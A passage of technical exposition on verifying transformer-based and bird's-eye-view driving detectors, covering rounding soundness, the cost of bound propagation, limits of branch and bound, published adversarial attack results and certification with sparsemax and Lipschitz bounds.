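PyRAT is the only tool in the 2026 competition described as floating-point sound, meaning that its bounds allow for rounding, and this guarantee covers only calculations on a CPU. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics card in 2025, but its 2026 machine had one. Some of its 70 transformer proofs may therefore lack the guarantee.

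Rounding has already caused problems for the organizers, such as the 2025 counterexamples that worked on one machine but not another. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits, within a small tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* explains that this changes the problem, because a property can be true for the original limits but false for the slightly relaxed ones. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and both answers would count as correct.

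The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy its limits exactly. The organizers then run the network on that input with fixed software on a CPU. If the output violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample overrides other tools' proofs. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result cannot count against a proof. The organizers acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so every verdict on such borderline cases depends on the software and hardware.

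For small networks, a verifier could remove much of the risk from rounding by requiring the lower bound on the margin to exceed the largest possible rounding error, instead of just zero. In a 32-bit sum of 3,072 products, rounding during the additions can cause an error of at most about 0.02 per cent of the products' combined magnitude, and usually far less. But the verifier would have to derive the largest possible error for the whole network, where each layer passes its errors on to the next.

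Low-precision versions of a network need their own proofs. Developers may convert a detector such as PETR to 8-bit numbers to make it run faster in a car. If an internal value ranges from −4 to 4, 8 bits allow steps of about 0.03, so rounding can shift the value by up to about 0.016. Shifts of this size throughout a network can easily change its output by more than a small proven margin. The verifier would have to analyse the 8-bit network or include these shifts in its bounds.

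Programming errors are a separate risk, and can be much larger than rounding errors. Shi and colleagues found one likely case when they compared published results on a network with sigmoid activations. The verifier Marabou had reportedly proved 96 of 100 images robust, but an attack found counterexamples for 8 of the 100, so at most 92 could be robust. This check works only if an attack can find counterexamples for some of the test images, and the transformer benchmark was designed to avoid such images.

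A more reliable safeguard would be for verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The competition's organizers name this as a longer-term goal. Checking such proofs would also show whether ACT really proved all 200 transformer properties.

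## The cost of computing bounds for a six-camera network

Computing bounds for a larger network takes more memory and time, and the bounds loosen at more operations. The amount of computation and the looseness depend mostly on how many input numbers may vary and how many nonlinear operations those inputs affect. By both measures, six-camera detectors are at least a thousand times larger than the transformers that researchers have verified against changes to every pixel.

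### The sizes side by side

The largest of those transformers is probably the text-recognition model that Shao and colleagues verified with STR-Cert. It has five layers and about 700,000 parameters, and it takes greyscale images of 2,000 pixels. Verification took an average of 14 seconds per image. They trained the model themselves because the published pre-trained versions were too large for their method.

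The larger of the two competition transformers has fewer parameters but more input values. The table compares it with BEVFormer and with a PETR-type detector that has StreamPETR's 900 queries, six images of 256 × 704 pixels and six decoder layers.

| | Competition transformer | PETR-type detector | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | At most 76,000 | Over 23 million | Over 42 million |
| Input numbers | 3,072 | 3.2 million | 25.9 million |
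| Tokens | 16 patches | 4,224 image tokens, 900 queries | 40,000 grid cells |
| Transformer layers | 3 | 6 | 6, plus the detection head |
| Scores or samples per head, all layers | 768 | 22.8 million | 3.84 million |
| Operations that loosen the bounds | Query-key and weight-value products, softmax, ReLU | The same, plus layer normalization | Softmax, layer normalization, ReLU, sampling at predicted positions |

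The parameter counts for the two detectors cover only their backbones, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. BEVFormer's deformable attention has no query-key scores, so its entry is the number of sampled positions, assuming that one camera sees each cell.

The largest numbers come from simple multiplication:

BEVFormer's input: 6 × 900 × 1600 × 3 = 25,920,000 numbers
PETR-type detector: 900 queries × 4,224 keys × 8 heads × 6 layers = 182,476,800 scores
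Competition transformer: 16 × 16 × 3 heads × 3 layers = 2,304 scores

The smaller competition transformer has 96 scores. The detector has about 79,000 times as many scores as the larger competition transformer, but only a few hundred times as many parameters.

### Carrying bounds forward

The two linear functions that a forward method stores for every intermediate value each need a coefficient for every input number that may vary. For BEVFormer's grid, with 256 values per cell, the lower functions alone require

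200 × 200 × 256 = 10.24 million values
10.24 million × 25.92 million inputs × 4 bytes = 1.06 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is about one petabyte, or a million gigabytes, and the upper functions need another petabyte. The best graphics card available to entrants in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* has 24 GB of memory, so storing each set of functions would take about 44,000 of these cards, or about 5,500 cards with 192 GB each.

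The same method needs little memory on a competition transformer. If each of its 16 tokens had 48 entries, the lower functions for one layer would take 9.4 megabytes.

Computing bounds for a PETR-type detector takes much less memory than for BEVFormer because the detector has 900 queries instead of 40,000 grid cells and uses smaller images. With 256 entries per query, the lower functions for one layer of queries take up about 3 terabytes. Those for the image tokens take up another 2.3 terabytes, even though each token depends on only one camera. A large cluster could hold all of them, but the verifier would have to repeat the calculation for every scene.

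Zonotopes have the same problem because each pixel that can vary independently needs its own noise term. With 3.2 million noise terms, the precise multiplication rule involves about 5 trillion pairs for a single attention score.

Interval bounds need none of these coefficients, so they are affordable for any BEV network, but they loosen far too quickly with depth.

### Working backward from the property

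A backward method starts from one margin and needs only one row of coefficients. Once it reaches the input, the bound has the form A · x + b, and its smallest value over the ball is

A · x₀ − ε Σⱼ |Aⱼ| + b

For BEVFormer, A has 25.9 million entries and takes up 104 megabytes, which easily fits on one card.

Preparing the relaxations takes the most computation. Before a verifier can place a plane below a product or a line above a ReLU, it needs lower and upper limits on that operation's inputs. The usual way to get them, described by Shi and colleagues in their 2024 paper, is to treat the intermediate layer as the output and run additional bound propagation. Layer normalization squares every entry of every token, so one such layer on BEVFormer's grid needs two limits for each of 10.24 million values, which takes 20.5 million backward passes.

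These passes can run in batches, so the petabyte never has to be in memory at once. A 24 GB card can hold about 230 rows of input coefficients if nothing else is on it. But each pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the part of the network it crosses. At a tenth of a second per pass, computing the bounds for this one layer would take 24 days.

For the PETR-type detector, the verifier must bound the attention scores. The queries in the first decoder layer are constants, but 152 million scores in the other five layers depend on uncertain queries. Bounding each of these scores above and below would take almost a year at the same speed. The verifier could instead bound only the query and key entries and combine their intervals. This takes about three days per layer, but it ignores how queries and keys vary together.

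Optimizing the relaxations takes additional memory. Each of the 152 million attention scores is a sum of 32 products of two uncertain numbers, one for each entry in a head, which makes 4.9 billion products in total. For each product, α,β-CROWN mixes two lower planes with one adjustable weight and two upper planes with another, a technique that Shi and colleagues described two years before the BuFFeT paper. Storing both weights for every product would take 39 GB.

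A compromise that takes less computation is to calculate the intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic and run a single backward pass at the end. This would be feasible on a BEV network, but the relaxations would have to cover the very wide intervals that interval arithmetic produces after several attention layers.

A backward method also takes more computation when a network has many outputs. Zhang and colleagues applied their expansion around the clean input to all 12 blocks of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, to check whether the predicted next token stays the same. They say that computing the derivatives for all 50,257 possible tokens is intractable. A BEV map head with 40,000 cells and two classes per cell has 80,000 outputs.

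The GPT-2 results, like the others that rely on a sampled error estimate, are not proofs. With a safety factor of 1.5, the method certified 54 per cent of 50 inputs at a radius of 0.002. Some certificates with this factor were wrong. Raising the factor to 2 removed the wrong ones but lowered the rate to 40 per cent.

### Fewer pixels or fewer free variables

The petabyte estimate assumes that every grid cell depends on every pixel. With fixed sampling, a cell that only one camera sees depends only on that camera's image until the grid cells exchange information. Dropping the coefficients that must be zero reduces the memory by a factor of six. Convolutions save more memory early in the backbone, where each feature depends on a small window of pixels. These savings disappear in PETR's decoder, where every query attends to all six images.

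Restricting the property saves much more. The table gives the memory for the lower functions on BEVFormer's grid.

| What may change | Free variables | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel in six images | 25.9 million | 1.06 petabytes |
| Every pixel in one image | 4.3 million | 177 terabytes |
| A patch of 32 × 32 pixels in one image | 3,072 | 126 gigabytes |
| A camera's position and orientation | 6 | 246 megabytes |
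| One angle | 1 | 41 megabytes |

A small patch has as many free variables as a whole CIFAR-10 image. It could represent a sticker on a sign or dirt on part of a lens, although such changes are usually larger than 1/255. A few GPUs would have enough memory to compute the bounds, but larger changes widen the intervals, which loosens the relaxations.

Memory is no longer a problem with six free variables. The homography method of Durand and colleagues produces suitable input for a forward verifier, but only for flat scenes. It computes pixel bounds up to 89 per cent faster than earlier work, and the bounds are up to 7 per cent tighter.

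The verifier can then also divide the input set, as on the cGAN benchmark. Cutting each of six ranges into four parts gives 4,096 boxes. At one minute per box, bounding the network on all of them would take just under three days. Each box may take longer, since a PETR-type detector has billions of products to bound.

### Why splitting cannot rescue loose bounds

Branch and bound worked well on small vision transformers, but it cannot tighten loose, quickly computed bounds enough when the looseness comes from too many places.

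The first ReLU layer of ResNet-50 has 64 × 128 × 352 values per camera at the smaller image size, or 17.3 million for six cameras. If only 5 per cent are undecided, there are about 865,000 undecided values. Suppose the bound is too low by 1 and each undecided value contributes equally to that gap. With a million subproblems, a verifier can make about 20 splits along every branch of the search tree. This removes 20 of the 865,000 contributions and raises the bound by about 0.00002. Doubling the computing time allows one more split per branch.

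In practice, contributions to the error are unequal, and splitting works well if a few of them make up most of it. A split can also tighten other bounds, but only if the verifier recomputes them. GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, skips this step, which takes a lot of computation.

Each open subproblem also needs its own set of intermediate bounds. GenBaB stores these in main memory and loads them onto the graphics card in batches. Shi and colleagues call the memory use highly manageable, which is true for their networks. For the PETR-type detector, the bounds on the attention scores alone take up 1.5 GB per subproblem. The competition machine with the 24 GB card has 128 GB of main memory, enough for 87 sets of these bounds. Storing only the changes from one subproblem to the next would save memory, but it would not reduce the time per subproblem.

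The search can take a long time even on convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. For a new benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of them, spending 35 days of computing without an answer. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent but more than doubled the number of timeouts, from 658 to 1,433. Certified accuracy fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent. At 8/255, widening barely changed the number of timeouts.

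Recent work tries to choose better splits. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate splits before committing to one. In the verifier Marabou, the procedure is as follows:

1. A quick rule picks 10 undecided ReLUs.
2. For each candidate, the verifier tries both cases and then splits each case once more.
3. It counts how many other ReLUs become decided and combines the counts a and b from two cases into the score ab / (a + b + 1).
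4. It splits on the candidate with the best score.

The score favours balanced splits. Deciding five ReLUs in each case gives a score of 2.3, while deciding nine in one case and one in the other gives 0.8. Each choice takes about 60 rounds of bound propagation, so the verifier uses the procedure only near the top of the search tree, where a bad split does the most damage. Lookahead increased the number of solved instances by up to 57 per cent. The digit classifiers in the Marabou tests had at most six layers of 256 neurons.

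Another approach reduces the need for splitting by bounding several neurons together. In the two-pixel example from the beginning, separate lines for the two ReLUs allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 3, although the true maximum is 2. A joint bound of h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 would prove the property without splitting. Computing joint bounds for all neurons takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a small subset, chosen with rules designed for branching. Their version of Marabou solved 49 per cent more queries on fully connected digit classifiers and took 17 per cent less time.

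These gains are useful on networks with up to a few thousand neurons, but they don't change how the search grows. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN gained a technique in 2025 that can cut running time by more than half on some control problems. If a search doubles with every level, halving the running time allows one more level in the same time, and even a thousandfold speedup allows only about ten.

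### What theory rules out

Complexity theory also limits what verifiers can do, but each result depends on a particular model of the network.

| Model | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network of fixed size, exact arithmetic | Does any input meeting given linear conditions lead to a bad output? | NP-complete |
| One attention head, at least two tokens that vary within boxes, uncertain query | What is the worst-case output? | NP-hard |
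| Recurrent network, input sequences of any length, exact arithmetic | Does the network accept any sequence? | Undecidable |
| Idealized transformer encoder, input sequences of any length, exact arithmetic | Does the encoder accept any sequence? | Undecidable |

The first result has been known since 2017, and the second is Ataei's. Neither result means that a particular network is hard to verify, as α,β-CROWN's proofs for VGG-16 show.

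A question about a kind of network is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network of that kind, however long it runs. Bollig's lecture notes cover the undecidability result for recurrent networks. Exact arithmetic matters because it lets a single number hold unlimited digits and serve as unlimited memory. The result is relevant to detectors such as BEVFormer and StreamPETR, which pass memory from frame to frame. A property about drives of any length resembles the undecidable question. Limiting the property to ten frames removes the resemblance, because a verifier can treat the ten frames as one long network of fixed size.

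The undecidability result for transformers likewise depends on allowing inputs of any length. A six-camera detector always receives the same number of pixels and stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so in principle one could test every allowed set of images. With 8-bit cameras and ε = 1/255, each of BEVFormer's 25.9 million input numbers can take at most three values, so the number of sets to test could have about 12.4 million digits.

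Even with exact arithmetic, fixed size and bounded inputs avoid most of the trouble as long as the network's output is continuous:

- If the smallest margin is above zero, cutting the input set into small enough boxes eventually makes interval bounds tight enough to prove every box.
- If some input has a negative margin, so do all inputs very close to it, and a fine enough grid of test points will find one.
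- If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the procedure may run forever.

Attention, layer normalization and interpolated sampling are continuous, but StreamPETR's selection of 256 queries is not. Splitting the input into smaller boxes is also far too slow in practice, because halving each of BEVFormer's input ranges once would produce a number of boxes with 7.8 million digits.

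## What attacks on bird's-eye-view detectors say about the most that could be certified

If one allowed input makes a detector miss a car, no sound verifier can prove that the detector finds the car for every allowed input, even with unlimited computing power. Attacks search for such inputs, so their successes set an upper limit on the certified rate. If an attack breaks the property for 30 of 100 instances, no sound verifier can certify more than 70, however tight its bounds are.

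Counterexamples limit how many inputs could be certified. This limit also applies to larger input sets, because a counterexample at ε = 0.1/255 still lies inside the ball at 1/255. The transformer tests used for GenBaB and the annual competition left out images with known counterexamples, so their certified rates don't reflect the limit. Attack studies on BEV detectors suggest that the limit is low for those detectors.

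### Small changes to every pixel

In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked seven detectors on the nuScenes validation set. The table gives mAP in per cent after ten steps of PGD, a gradient-based attack, with ε in units of 1/255. DETR3D uses object queries that read image features at projected 3D points, and FCOS3D processes each image separately.

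| Detector | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet (predicted depth) | 29.2 | 17.2 | 11.6 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| BEVDepth (predicted depth) | 33.2 | 21.0 | 14.6 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| DETR3D (attention) | 34.7 | 19.5 | 12.2 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| BEVFormer (attention) | 37.0 | 15.7 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
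| FCOS3D (separate images) | 29.8 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 14.6 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

At ε = 1/255, the radius in the competition's transformer benchmark, BEVFormer loses 96 per cent of its mAP under attack. At a tenth of that radius it loses more than half. The standard property treats pixel values as real numbers, so it covers all of these attacks. A property limited to images that an 8-bit camera can record might still hold at the smallest radii, because such a camera records only whole brightness steps.

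Detectors that also use lidar do much better when the attack changes only the images. At ε = 1/255, BEVFusion falls from 68.5 to 30.7 per cent and TransFusion from 67.2 to 48.7 per cent.

Memory can raise or lower the limit on what could be certified, depending on which frames an attacker may change. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked every frame that BEVFormer received. Its NDS averaged 14.5 per cent across their attacks with memory and 15.9 without, although memory improves its score on clean images. For BEVDepth they left the earlier frame untouched, and memory raised the attacked score from 14.9 to 21.4. A property that holds the memory fixed is therefore more likely to be true, and it is also easier to compute bounds for.

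### Predicted depth compared with attention

The results of Zhu and colleagues don't clearly favour either kind of view transformation. At ε = 1/255 the two depth-based detectors score slightly higher on mAP, but the attention-based ones score higher on NDS: 15.9 per cent for DETR3D and 11.7 for BEVFormer, against 6.8 for BEVDet and 7.0 for BEVDepth. Half of NDS is mAP and the other half measures the accuracy of the boxes that still match an object, so BEVFormer's mAP of 1.6 contributes only 0.8 points to its 11.7.

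Image size explains part of the difference. When Zhu and colleagues retrained the depth-based detectors on images with twice the width and height, NDS under the same attack rose to 10.8 for BEVDet and 11.0 for BEVDepth, close to BEVFormer's score.

Xie and colleagues conclude that detectors without depth prediction may be more robust. They tested attacks with ε = 5/255 on a small subset of nuScenes and averaged the results over attacks of 1 to 50 steps. When the attack targeted the predicted classes, mAP averaged 8.0 per cent for DETR3D, 6.5 for BEVDepth, 6.2 for BEVFormer without memory, 5.6 for PETR and 3.8 for BEVDet. These averages probably overstate worst-case performance, because each step moved a pixel by at most 0.1/255 and the shorter attacks could cover only a small part of the allowed range.

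A stronger attack, AutoPGD, left DETR3D with 5.2 per cent, BEVDet with 2.0 and PETR with 0.9. Of the two attention-based detectors, DETR3D therefore scored higher than BEVDet, which predicts depth, and PETR scored lower. If a designer prefers predicted depth because it is easier to verify, these results give little reason to switch.

But an easily verified view transformation doesn't make the whole network robust. In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that mark vehicles on a BEV map, at radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. The average overlap score of Simple-BEV, whose view transformation is linear, fell from 55.7 to 11.9 per cent. Lift-Splat-Shoot's score fell from 33.0 to 9.2 per cent, and BEVFormer's from 46.7 to 18.7 per cent.

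### Average precision does not count failures

None of these scores directly gives a maximum certified rate. Suppose a detector finds all ten objects in a test with no false boxes, and an attack adds 90 false boxes with higher confidence. The detector still finds every object, but its average precision falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent or less. Zhu and colleagues saw the attack on BEVFormer produce many false boxes in empty areas. These boxes violate a property that forbids false detections, but not one that only requires a particular car to stay detected.

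Average precision can also hide failures. If each of 100 frames contains 20 objects and an attack makes the detector miss one object per frame, average precision may fall by only about 5 points. Yet all 100 frames violate a property that requires every object to be detected.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a detector is robust. Zhu and colleagues also used FGSM, a single-step attack, which reduced BEVFormer's mAP to 5.4 per cent at ε = 2/255 but only to 6.6 per cent at 8/255. The larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, so the true worst-case mAP can't be higher at 8/255. FGSM was further from finding the worst case there, and PGD reduced mAP to 0.2 per cent at the same ε.

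Different versions of the same attack can also give very different results. Under PGD, BEVFormer's NDS averaged 28.2 per cent over radii of 1, 2 and 4/255 in tests by Zhuo and colleagues, but 8.5 per cent in tests by Zhu and colleagues. The two studies used different versions of BEVFormer and different attack objectives, so the higher figure is not evidence that a higher NDS could be certified.

### Distortions, patches and paint

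Properties with few free variables need much less memory to verify, but they can still be false. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used only the detectors' outputs to search for harmful colour changes, motion blur, and combinations of scaling and shifting. Scaling and shifting an image takes four numbers, or 24 for six cameras, with limits of about 10 per cent.

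A count of the objects that still had a matching box, made on five frames, is closer to what a certified rate measures. The table gives averages per frame for PETR with a ResNet-50 backbone. The last column is the share of originally matched objects that could still be certified.

| Change | Matched objects, random search | Matched objects, optimized search | Ceiling on certified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
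| None | 38.4 | 38.4 | 100% |
| Colour | 24.4 | 23.2 | 60% |
| Motion blur | 23.6 | 21.4 | 56% |
| Scaling and shifting | 19.6 | 14.4 | 37.5% |

For scaling and shifting, at least 24 of the 38.4 objects lost their match, so no verifier could certify more than 37.5 per cent of them. Random search alone would have given a limit of 51 per cent. Searching separately for each object might lower the limit further, because this search had to use one setting per frame against all the objects together. The allowed shifts are far larger than the camera motions in the MetaRoom certificates, so proofs for small motions remain possible.

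In a wider test of ten detectors, BEVFormer without memory fell from 31.9 per cent mAP to 18.7 under colour changes, 18.0 under blur and 13.1 under scaling and shifting. BEVDet fell from 30.0 to exactly zero under all three. Wang and colleagues suggest that the way BEVDet varies its training images may explain this. Scores of zero under three such different changes could also come from a fault in the test.

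A patch attack changes only a small area of the image but can use any colours there. When Zhu and colleagues placed a patch covering 1 per cent of each object's image box, BEVFormer's mAP fell from 37.0 to 12.7 per cent, and with a patch covering 5 per cent it fell to 4.9. Limiting the patch to a few thousand pixel values may make the bounds feasible to compute, but the robustness property will often be false.

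Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, tested a printed pattern on a full-size Audi. The larger BEVFormer lost 49.6 per cent of the detections it had made of the car in ordinary paint, and two versions of BEVDet lost 64.4 and 42.1 per cent. These counts of failures are somewhat uncertain because the two paint schemes were photographed separately and a box that overlapped the car too little also counted as a loss.

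### Retrained and defended detectors

Training on attacked images could raise the limit on what can be certified, as it probably did for the small transformers in the verification tests. In simulation, the camouflage cut the larger BEVFormer's average precision on the car from 61.8 to 19.1 per cent, and fine-tuning on 500 camouflaged examples brought it back to 61.5. A smaller BEVFormer fell from 72.1 to 28.5 and recovered only to 47.9. Lyu and colleagues generated the fine-tuning examples with the same camouflage, so these scores don't show how the retrained detectors would handle a new pattern.

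Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. *SABER* (2025) reports fine-tuning BEVDet for two epochs after replacing 10 per cent of the training images with PGD examples. An adversarial 3D object optimized against the original BEVDet still substantially reduced the fine-tuned model's mAP and NDS. Because the training was light and the object lies outside the pixel ball, the result is weak evidence of what thorough training could achieve within that ball.

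Zhuo and colleagues leave the detector's backbone unchanged and add a module that predicts the current BEV grid from the previous one and the car's movement, then uses attention to take matching information from the current images. Under PGD, this raises BEVFormer's average NDS from 28.2 to 50.2 per cent, close to its clean score of 51.8. The result shows an equal rise in the most that could be certified only if the attack targeted the complete network, including the new module, and Zhuo and colleagues don't say that it did when they describe the attacks. The module also adds four transformer blocks and another attention step, which would loosen a verifier's bounds.

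*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies adversarial training to two networks that also plan the car's path. It adds noise to the networks' internal representations, so the noise limits don't correspond to a perturbation radius for the images. Attacks are also covering more of the driving system. *AdvMTO* (2026) optimizes objects to escape detection by both cameras and lidar over several frames.

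### Weather and sensor faults

Detectors score much higher in tests with natural disturbances than under attack. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboBEV, a benchmark that simulates eight disturbances, including snow, fog, darkness, motion blur and failed cameras, at three levels of severity. On average, DETR3D keeps 70.8 per cent of the NDS it achieves on undisturbed images, BEVFormer 60.4 per cent and BEVDet 51.8 per cent. BEVFormer keeps 80.9 per cent in bright light but 35.9 per cent in snow.

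RoboBEV samples these conditions without searching for the worst one, so its averages put no lower limit on performance in other snow or fog. Under PGD at ε = 1/255, BEVFormer keeps only 24 per cent of its NDS, although the images look almost unchanged. A single missed pedestrian in a simulated snow scene would disprove a property whose input set included that scene, but an average NDS doesn't show how many such cases there are.

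### How much of the gap comes from the networks

The table counts proofs and counterexamples separately to show how many instances each one decides. Instances with neither remain undecided. Bound-propagation tools have not yet proved anything about six-camera detectors, so the first column is zero for those detectors. The first row is the large MNIST attention network on which Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB.

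| Network and allowed change | Proved | Shown false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST attention network, ε = 0.02 | 46% | 4% | 50% |
| PETR, scaling and shifting | 0% | At least 62.5% | At most 37.5% |
| BEVFormer, printed camouflage | 0% | About 50% | About 50% |

On the MNIST network, better verifiers could in principle raise the certified rate from 46 to as much as 96 per cent. On PETR, more than half of the gap comes from the detector itself, so better bounds cannot close that part.

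The attack studies don't report how many objects are lost when pixels change by 1/255. BEVFormer's mAP of 1.6 per cent suggests that very few frames would satisfy a property that covers every object and forbids false boxes. For that property, the network is probably the main obstacle at this radius. The share of frames that could be certified may be considerably higher for a property that only requires one clearly visible car to stay detected, or for radii below 0.1/255. In those cases loose bounds could be the larger problem, but counts of lost objects would be needed to tell.

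## Attention redesigned for verification, and weaker guarantees

Researchers who cannot get tight bounds on standard attention can either change the network to make it easier to bound or settle for a guarantee that does not cover every input.

### Sparsemax in place of softmax

Sparsemax turns scores into weights that add up to one, as softmax does, but without exponentials. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

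pᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0),  with τ chosen so that Σᵢ pᵢ = 1

The usual algorithm sorts the scores from highest to lowest and finds the largest k for which 1 + k·sₖ is greater than s₁ + … + sₖ. The threshold is then τ = (s₁ + … + sₖ − 1)/k. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, k is 2 and τ is 0.3, which gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

Once the order of the scores and k are fixed, every weight is a linear function of the scores. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used this in *Are Transformers More Robust?* to write a one-layer transformer as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Binary variables encode the sorted order, the value of k and the state of each ReLU. The query-key products, the weight-value products and the division by k become quadratic constraints, for example τ·k = s₁ + … + sₖ − 1. With layer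 normalization's division left out, the program describes the network exactly, and its solution is the smallest change to the input that flips the answer.

Sparsemax removes only the exponentials. The products remain, and the solver, Gurobi, needs branch and bound to handle them.

The network warns of lane departures on motorways by predicting whether a car will leave its lane within a second, on which side and when. Its input is 14 features at each of ten time steps, such as the distance to the lane centre and the time to collision with nearby vehicles, rather than an image. The network has about 1,600 neurons and two attention heads of length 4. Only 12 of the input numbers could vary, because the earlier time steps and the last step's two yes-or-no features were fixed.

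Even this small problem needed about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. Five test cases averaged 2,367 seconds, and some hit the one-hour limit. Adding interval bounds on the sparsemax weights and a search that starts close to the original input and moves outward in steps cut the average to 223 seconds.

Sparsemax was about as accurate as softmax on this task. With one layer, it predicted the direction correctly in 98.3 per cent of cases, compared with 98.0 for softmax. With two layers, sparsemax was correct in 98.5 per cent of cases and softmax in 98.6.

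Liao and colleagues then compared five of these transformers with five similar-sized networks without attention, on 20 inputs each. At a radius of 0.01, the solver proved all 100 cases for the networks without attention but only 69 for the transformers. In the other 31 cases, the nearest counterexample was on average 0.004 away from the input. An incomplete verifier could not have shown that the transformers themselves were weaker.

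### Sparsemax in a BEV network

The same encoding would be far too large for a camera network. Sorting K scores takes a K × K matrix of binary variables. If BEVDet-Tiny used sparsemax for its depth weights, each of its 4,224 image positions would need 59 × 59 binary variables for sorting and 59 more for k, which is about 15 million across all positions.

The condition that the weights add up to one determines τ without sorting, because the sum of max(sᵢ − τ, 0) falls as τ rises. One binary variable per score is therefore enough, which reduces the total to 249,216. That is still 100 times as many as in the lane-departure network, even without counting the ReLUs in the backbone. Exact solving is therefore realistic today only for small modules that run after perception, such as the lane-departure network.

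Sparsemax could help ordinary bound propagation more. It gives zero weight to any score that is at least 1 below the highest. In the earlier PETR example, a truck's tokens scored 6 higher than the background tokens. If every score can change by up to 2, the gap is still at least 2, so sparsemax gives the truck all the attention. With softmax, the truck is guaranteed only 7 per cent of the attention.

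A detector trained with sparsemax might have different scores, and Liao and colleagues' accuracy results on 140 input numbers are weak evidence of how accurate it would be on images.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

If L is a Lipschitz constant of a function f, then for any two inputs

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · |x′ − x|

where the bars stand for ℓ2 length. A small L would give a certificate without bounding every neuron for every image.

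Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant L that holds for all inputs. Suppose a one-dimensional query q attends to two tokens, t and −t, which serve as both keys and values. The scores are qt and −qt, and the output is t · tanh(qt). Raising q from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 if t = 1, by 1.0 if t = 10 and by 76 if t = 100. The slope at q = 0 is t², which is unbounded because t can be arbitrarily large.

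*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, likewise explains that in the general case the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. If the inputs are bounded, a Lipschitz constant exists. *How Smooth Is Attention?* proves that this constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, and that this rate is tight for reasonable sequence lengths.

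### From a local bound to a certified radius

A certificate needs only a local bound. Suppose that no allowed change of length ε can move the network's vector of class scores by more than δ. If the score of the correct class falls by a and a rival's score rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ δ², so a + b is at most √2 · δ. The answer cannot change if

margin > √2 · δ

With a Lipschitz constant L, δ is Lε, and the certified radius is margin/(√2 · L). For a margin of 3 and L = 10, the radius is 0.21.

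*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) derives such a bound, called LoFAST. It splits the change in attention's output into two parts. The first part keeps the attention weights fixed and changes only the values. This part is linear, so its largest effect is a singular value that can be computed exactly. The second part covers the change in the weights. LoFAST bounds this part more loosely, but it is small if the token vectors are short and ε is small.

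LoFAST's bound was very tight on a single attention layer with a residual addition. At ε = 0.05, a gradient search changed the output by 0.143, and the proven upper limit on the change was 0.146. An older bound, from SpecFormer, was 90.6.

Havens and colleagues kept dot-product attention but changed most of what surrounds it in order to certify whole networks. They replaced layer normalization with a step that only shortens long vectors, gave the feed-forward layers a Lipschitz constant of 1, and limited the size of the value and output matrices. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly and the verifier certified.

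| Layers | α,β-CROWN, ε = 0.02 | LoFAST, ε = 0.02 | α,β-CROWN, ε = 0.05 | LoFAST, ε = 0.05 | Seconds per image, α,β-CROWN and LoFAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.2 | 29.1 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 6.7 and 0.055 |
| 4 | 42.9 | 28.9 | Failed | 11.9 | 13.3 and 0.077 |
| 5 | 44.7 | 27.6 | Failed | 8.3 | 20.4 and 0.094 |

LoFAST was more than 100 times faster, and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory at six layers. The two methods certified partly different sets of images. Running LoFAST first and α,β-CROWN on the remaining images raised the certification rate for a three-layer network at ε = 0.05 from 14.4 to 20.0 per cent and took less time than α,β-CROWN alone.

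These are ℓ2 radii. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √3072/255, or 0.22. At a radius of 0.1, LoFAST certified only 3 per cent of images when the model had three layers and none when it had five. The results therefore do not cover the pixel-wise ball used in the competition.

### Using the attention weights themselves

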